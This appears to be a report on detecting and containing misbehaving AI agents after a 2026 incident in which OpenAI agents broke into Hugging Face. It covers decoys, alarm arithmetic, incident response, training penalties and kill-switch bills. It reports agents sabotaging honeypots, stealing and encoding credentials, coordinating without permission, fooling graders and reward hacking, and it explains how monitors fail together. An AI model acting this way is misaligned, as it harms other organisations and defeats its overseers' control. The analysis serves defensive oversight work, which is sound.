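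Horizon3.ai concludes that decoys now detect AI more reliably than they detect human experts, which seems too strong a claim to base on a questionnaire. Marking a line in a list had no downside for the models, and they had no reason to fear setting off an alarm. They may have treated the task as a search for anything worth testing, in which case marking a suspected trap would still be reasonable. The result does show that a model's written suspicion is a poor predictor of what it will do next.

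Live tests give some evidence that decoys can catch AI agents that suspect a trap. In runs where Pasquini and colleagues used hidden instructions, 12 of 21 agents called the server a honeypot or trap but kept attacking it. Those agents also warned the people they were working for, so a suspicious agent could tell others about a decoy even while setting it off.

The agents in the study by Cordeiro and colleagues were more cautious in some ways. After learning that honeypots were present, agents that had the explanation of honeypot signs decided to avoid 40 percent of the targets they had planned to attack, while agents without it decided to avoid 23 percent. But when the software offered the better-informed agents a way to sabotage decoys they had identified, they accepted in 655 of 663 cases. The prompt described the work as an authorised test, which probably made them more willing.

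One form of sabotage disabled a honeypot without leaving an entry in its log. A honeypot should therefore send its alarm to a separate system as soon as an intruder connects, and staff should check regularly that it still responds correctly.

No agent in these studies was hiding from its own developer. An AI company would most like to know how often an agent that is hiding from it uses a decoy key after suspecting a trap, but questionnaires and authorised attacks cannot measure this.

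### How many decoys would an agent hit?

A simple calculation shows how much recognition matters. Suppose that a fifth of the credentials an agent can find are decoys, and that it tries ten at random from a large collection. The chance that it hits at least one decoy is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89 percent.

Now suppose the agent recognises and skips nine decoys in ten. Of every 100 credentials, 80 are real and 20 are decoys. The agent skips 18 of the decoys, which leaves 82 credentials that it is willing to try, including two decoys. If it tries ten of those, the chance of hitting at least one decoy is

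1 − (80/82)^10 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

| Share of credentials that are decoys | Decoys the agent skips | Hit after 1 try | Hit after 10 tries | Hit after 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 20% | Half | 11% | 69% | 97% |
| 20% | Nine in ten | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| 50% | Nine in ten | 9% | 61% | 94% |

The chance of catching an agent depends on the share of decoys it skips, not the share it recognises. If an agent recognised every decoy but skipped only 20 percent of them, as in the Horizon3.ai questionnaire, it would still have an 84 percent chance of hitting one within ten tries. An agent that needs only one password and chooses it carefully would be very hard to catch with decoys.

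Planting more decoys raises the chance of catching an agent, and software can generate them easily. With as many decoys as real credentials, even an agent that skips nine in ten decoys has a 61 percent chance of using at least one in its first ten tries. But honest agents would come across the decoys more often too.

The calculation also assumes that the agent judges each decoy separately. If all the decoys came from one template, an agent that recognised the first would probably recognise the rest. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of recognising the template and otherwise notices nothing. The chance of an alarm after ten tries is then 10 percent of 89 percent, or about 9 percent. Varying the decoys may therefore help more than adding more of them. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same decoys, and agents that exchange notes, as OpenAI's did, could warn each other about a decoy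 one of them had recognised.

### Does suspicion slow an agent down?

Even if an agent avoids every decoy, it may lose time deciding which passwords to trust. OpenAI argued this in its talk, and a study of human attackers, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, supports it. Among 130 professional security testers, those who knew that decoys might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they could not identify the decoys. Bridges and colleagues add that an attacker with a valuable secret technique has a reason to check for honeypots before using it.

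Tracebit tested how false leads and distractions affect AI agents in 773 runs in an Amazon cloud environment. Seven models had up to two hours to reach protected data, run code or gain more privileges. The environment already contained ordinary decoys, and Tracebit added nine kinds of false lead and distraction. Agents achieved at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without these additions, compared with 13 of 70 runs with all nine.

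One addition was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. For four of the models, this report alone reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early. Suspicion can therefore protect real systems as well as expose an agent to decoys, at least while agents believe what they read.

More capable models were harder to stop. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with every distraction present, although its average running time rose from 9 minutes to 81. The delay helps only if a company can respond in that time, and OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping its agents after the July 19 alert.

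Tracebit, which sells decoys, chose the test's environment, distractions and measures of success. It reasonably left out runs in which the model refused the task or the provider blocked it, since those runs do not test the decoys. The published results give no detection rate for the ordinary decoys, so they support the claim that decoys delay agents but not that decoys work as an alarm.

However, on one question in the Horizon3.ai questionnaire, bait reduced people's attacks on real weaknesses by 22 percent but made no statistically clear difference for the models, because they tended to mark the bait and the real weakness together. A single decoy may do little to distract an agent that can try everything, but a false report that changes the agent's view of the whole network may have much more effect.

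Suspicion would also slow honest agents inside an AI company. If staff tell agents that some credentials are decoys, an agent may sensibly ask before using a key it has found, but it may also refuse to use one it needs. Two other attack programs that Cordeiro and colleagues tested wrongly called the real service a honeypot in about 19 percent of the cases they judged. If agents rejected valid credentials at that rate, researchers would probably try to have the decoys removed.

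### Training data and the cost of deceiving models

Decoys lose their value as knowledge of them spreads. Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset", and Tracebit expects its own research to end up in new models' training data. Published knowledge has also helped human attackers. Bridges and colleagues describe a study that used 20 known response patterns to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet, many left with default settings.

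Another problem is that an AI company trains the agents it wants to catch, so a model may learn about the decoys from internal documents, the code that creates them or transcripts of earlier alarms. Reinforcement learning could be worse, because an agent that gets a low score whenever it touches a decoy during training might learn to recognise decoys instead of learning to leave other people's passwords alone. Companies should keep decoy designs and alarm records out of training data and out of any store their agents can search.

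Defenders can also replace decoys regularly. Pasquini and colleagues built a system in which AI agents design a decoy, attack it and revise it. After each attack, the attacking agent reports whether it suspected a honeypot. An AI company could similarly test decoys on copies of its own models, then reset the copies so they don't remember the test. However, a model trying to avoid detection might pretend not to notice the decoy.

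Frequent deception could also cause wider harm if it teaches models to doubt that their surroundings are real. Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake when it broke into a real company's database. A model that often meets fake servers and passwords has more reason to make it, and may then do real damage because it thinks its actions have no consequences. No study has measured this effect for live decoys.

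The risk of misleading honest agents probably depends on the type of decoy. An unused key planted in a file gives an honest agent no false information about its task, and most honest agents will never try it. A fake report about which systems are real could mislead any agent that reads it, including one that staff have sent to repair those systems. For a company watching its own agents, planted keys seem the better choice, even though the fake report stopped many agents in Tracebit's trial.

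## How many false alarms would tripwires raise, and what should follow a real one?

Honest agents seldom use a decoy key, but they do many things that resemble hidden training or theft. Because real violations are rare, most alarms from chip readings or network traffic will be false, even if the detectors are accurate. A company has to reduce alarms to a number its staff can investigate. It also has to decide in advance who will act on them, since OpenAI's staff received a correct alert in June and let the run continue.

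### One hidden run among 10,000 jobs

Suppose that a company runs 10,000 permitted jobs a day and that an agent hides one training run among them. The company watches its chips with a detector that has a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured for theirs. On an average day the detector raises

10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 false alarms.

If it catches 90 percent of hidden runs, then

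chance that an alarm is real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 306) ≈ 0.3 percent,

or about one in 340. A perfect detection rate would improve this only to one in 307. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009 percent.

Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that one analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift. At that rate, investigating 306 alarms a day would take 10 to 15 analysts. The estimate comes from a security vendor and concerns ordinary security alerts. An alarm about hidden training could take longer to investigate, because somebody may have to read the job's code. Analysts who have found hundreds of harmless alarms in a row will also reasonably expect the next one to be harmless.

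The figure of 306 is also based on one verdict per job. If the detector gave a new verdict every 30 seconds, an hour-long job would get 120 of them. With independent errors, about 98 percent of harmless hour-long jobs would be flagged at least once. Real errors probably repeat within a job, which would lower that percentage, but the company still needs a rule for combining the verdicts, such as the running total in the replay monitor for model answers. It also has to exclude jobs approved as training from the count of false alarms, since the detector is right to flag them.

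### Requiring two alarms or accepting either

The company could investigate only the jobs that set off two different alarms. Suppose the second alarm reruns part of each job and compares the results, and it also catches 90 percent of hidden runs but wrongly flags only 1 percent of permitted jobs. If the two alarms err independently, the second would flag only 1 percent of the first's 306 daily false alarms, or about three a day. But only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of hidden runs would set off both alarms.

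If the company instead investigates any job that sets off either alarm, it misses a hidden run only when both alarms fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so the detection rate rises to 99 percent. But the number of false alarms rises to 306 + 100 − 3 = 403, subtracting three because three jobs set off both alarms and would otherwise be counted twice.

| Jobs to investigate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
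|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the chip detector | 90% | 306 | 0.3% |
| Flagged by the repeat check | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both | 81% | 3 | 21% |
| Flagged by either | 99% | 403 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by any two of three alarms | 97% | 7 | 12% |

The last row adds a third independent alarm with the same rates as the repeat check. This looks like the best compromise, because a run can no longer go unnoticed just because one alarm fails, and analysts no longer waste time when only one goes off by mistake. Requiring both of two alarms takes less computing, though, because the company can repeat only the 306 jobs that the chip detector flags. The other combinations require repeating all 10,000.

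These probabilities all depend on how often hidden runs occur, which nobody knows. If one occurred once a month instead of once a day, fewer than 1 percent of the jobs flagged by both alarms would be real violations.

A good decoy might do better than either detector. With the invented rates from the earlier example, honest agents use a decoy key in one task out of 10,000 and a misbehaving agent uses it half the time. A company with 10,000 tasks a day and one misbehaving agent would get about one false alarm a day, and one alarm in three would be real. The decoy would miss half of the misbehaving agents, so the company would still want the detectors.

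### Alarms that fail together

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that the chip detector and the repeat check make errors independently, because an unusual but harmless job could trigger both. If the repeat check wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless jobs that the chip detector flags, instead of one in 100, the pair raises about 31 false alarms a day instead of three.

Shared failures also hide real violations. Suppose that in 5 percent of cases an agent gains control of something that both alarms depend on and silences them together. If each alarm still catches 90 percent of hidden runs overall, the chance that both miss a run is about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent if they failed independently. Adding more alarms that depend on the same thing would not bring that chance below 5 percent.

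Two alarms that read the same log both fail if an agent can edit that log. Sharing an administrator account or credential creates just as much danger. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes how, late on July 11, one stolen credential gave OpenAI's agents administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters. A configuration error had given a shared account far more power than it needed. An intruder with that account could perhaps have reached every alarm on those clusters, even if the alarms looked independent. In OpenAI's own network, the agents read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

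Alarms can also fail together if the same AI model reviews their output. Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they followed the model in treating its surroundings as simulated, and several monitors built on one model might all make that mistake. The reviewing model might also refuse to analyse the output. Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyse its intrusion because their safeguards blocked the attack data.

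OpenAI concludes in its technical report that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent controls, and that companies should expect models to attack those controls. It also warns that gaps can open when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Two alarms that were independent when staff installed them may therefore not remain independent. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

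A company could stage violations to test whether two alarms fail independently. If they do, and each misses 10 percent of 200 staged violations, about two should get past both. If ten do, the alarms probably share a weakness. This test finds only the shared weaknesses that the staged violations expose, and an agent that deliberately searches for others, such as a shared password, may find them.

### The alert that Hugging Face did not escalate

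Hugging Face's first disclosure said that correlating several signals had revealed the break-in. Its longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on July 27 and is less flattering. According to noze, several layers of the company's security produced signals, but the system did not raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, and nobody put the signals together during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* instead reports that the system did correlate the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team, so in both versions the company had the evidence before anyone acted on it.

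According to OpenAI, its agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11. Their last recorded action came about 46 hours later, at 14:14 on July 13 according to noze, after the security team had cut their network access. But OpenAI says the agents went from one server process to administrator control across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so an alert on the first evening could have prevented much of the damage.

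Hugging Face now alerts a responder within minutes of any high-severity signal. This change works only if the system classifies the signal as severe, the step that failed in July. The company could also alert someone when several minor signals involve the same account, or when a moderate one goes unread for an hour.

OpenAI's on-call staff received the June 27 alert and let the run continue, so a better detector would not have changed their decision.

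### Identifying the agent and keeping the evidence

After an alarm, staff need to know which agent caused it and what else that agent can reach. Finding out may be slow when many jobs share one credential, as they did at OpenAI. The company is developing a tool that can halt test runs by type of job, type of agent or task. Responders could then stop a whole group before identifying the agent responsible, but this would also halt more legitimate work than stopping that agent alone.

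Finding every copy of a model can take longer still. By July 23, four days after the alert, OpenAI's records listed all jobs using the family of research models behind the incident as shut down. On July 29 the company found and shut down another version that had been receiving little traffic. Without a full list of where a model is running, a company cannot be sure it has stopped every copy.

Staff should save the evidence before they clean up. When OpenAI took its package server offline on July 5, it preserved the server's storage. Later it preserved the files that agents had stored on an outside service, and the Hugging Face passwords among them connected the two companies' investigations. If responders had deleted those files, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn that its own agents were responsible. Shutting down a machine can also erase whatever is only in its memory, so it is better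 to disconnect it from the network and freeze it first, if staff can do so quickly.

The most useful records may be on someone else's computers. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. Investigators therefore need the complete records, since a summary written during the incident would leave out whatever they did not yet know how to read.

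### Who may stop a run, and when a pause should be automatic

If the company automatically paused every job that the chip detector flagged, it would pause about 340 harmless jobs for each hidden run it stopped. That is worthwhile only if a hidden run does more than 340 times as much harm as a needless pause. Pausing only the jobs that set off both alarms would lower the ratio to about four. Automatic pauses therefore suit alarms that are rarely false, or combinations of alarms, while a person can check a single uncertain alarm before any job is paused.

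How much a pause wastes depends on the job. A small experiment can usually wait half an hour. Pausing a training run on all 10,000 chips for the same time would waste 5,000 chip-hours, as much as 17 of the fine-tuning runs in the ledger example. But agents can do a lot of harm in half an hour, so a company might immediately cut a job's network access and let its calculations continue until someone has checked the alarm. This would limit theft and break-ins, but not unsanctioned training inside the cluster.

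Stopping a job should require less authority than restarting it, because stopping a harmless test only delays researchers, while restarting a dangerous one may cause the company to lose control of it again. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back online by the next day. Whoever approves a restart should therefore have evidence that staff understand the agents' behaviour as well as the software flaw, and preferably should not be the person whose project is waiting.

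### OpenAI's changes to alerting and incident response

OpenAI announced on August 26 that it was setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. For models in its more powerful Astra class, the requirement covers all use with tools.

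When one of these monitors finds concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, it calls in responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If OpenAI meets both targets, a severe alert should lead to a pause within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on July 19. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt most of the Hugging Face attack, but it would be too slow to stop a quick theft of weights, since a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 450 gigabytes in that time. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when responders do not answer, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

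The 30-minute rule makes staff justify continuing a run, whereas in June the run continued by default. But the rule might not have changed the June decision, because the responders knew the alert was real and misjudged only how serious it was. The rule also appears in OpenAI's plan for reasoning monitors, while the June alert came from a network security tool.

Another part of the plan fits that case better. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The list will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which responders had seen by June 27. OpenAI promises in the plan to specify who makes the decisions but does not name the positions. It has published no drill results and no figures on how often the new alerts are false.

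A serious alarm can also stop work far beyond the job that caused it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI suspended some training after the incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. Staff who know an alarm may do this could hesitate to call it real, which is another reason to settle the rules beforehand.

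### Should training penalise a model for setting off alarms?

A company could use alarms to improve a model as well as to catch it, by lowering the model's reward in reinforcement learning whenever it sets one off. This is disputed because the model can avoid the penalty either by stopping the forbidden behaviour or by continuing it without setting off the alarm.

Suppose an agent cheats on 100 training tasks, and training penalises the 90 cases that the alarm catches. The other ten still earn a reward. If the alarm missed those ten by chance, the agent learns nothing about evasion. But if they shared a feature that kept the alarm from going off, training strengthens that feature along with the cheating. The problem is worst on impossible tasks, where only undetected cheating can earn a reward. Some of the ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible.

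OpenAI's investigation gives the worry some support. Its agents tried to alter their transcripts to fool the automated graders but made little effort to fool human reviewers. We would expect this if training teaches agents to satisfy whatever scores them. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI does not report that those agents had been penalised for setting off alarms.

But if a company notices cheating and leaves the reward in place, training continues to reinforce it. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was not supposed to see. It used a flaw in the test to copy the hidden original, and the resulting reward reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the July incident.

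Removing the caught examples from training is a milder option, but the undetected ones would still earn rewards. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent facing an impossible task can then score well honestly. OpenAI also plans wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. Its plan does not specify whether these will judge the same written reasoning that its monitors rely on. If they do, an agent might learn to write reasoning that looks more innocent.

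The safest policy is probably to penalise violations that staff have confirmed and to keep some alarms out of training. If the alarms used in training stop going off while the reserved ones still do, the model has probably learned evasion. The reserved alarms have to be different enough that a trick learned against one set does not work on the other. Staff also have to avoid repeatedly retraining the model until the reserved alarms stop going off, because that would select for evasion too, though more slowly.

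### What the law requires

When an alarm reveals a real violation, the company may have to tell the authorities, but existing reporting duties may not cover even a serious case. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, argues that the July incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Bailey does not explain which conditions the incident failed to meet. The article appeared on July 27, a month before OpenAI disclosed how far its agents had gone, so it is an early reading, not a legal ruling. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the day after discovering it.

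Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. OpenAI's late discovery of another running version in July suggests that maintaining this ability would take some work.

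The bill's reporting duty is narrower. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the duty covers events with at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, and any "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the last term means a risky action the developer did not intend. Training that a model concealed from monitoring could qualify, even if nobody was hurt.

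However, the duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the bill, yet that incident began in a structured test. The break-in arguably took place outside the test, because Hugging Face's servers were never part of it, but a developer could answer that the agents were being tested throughout. The draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything, which may explain why it doesn't settle this case. An exemption that ended when an agent left its permitted environment would be clearer.

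Congress made little progress on such bills in the following months. In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of three AI proposals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, then sought unanimous consent for a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A single objection is enough to defeat such a request, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it on September 16 (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). By September 29, Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The House bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January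 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.
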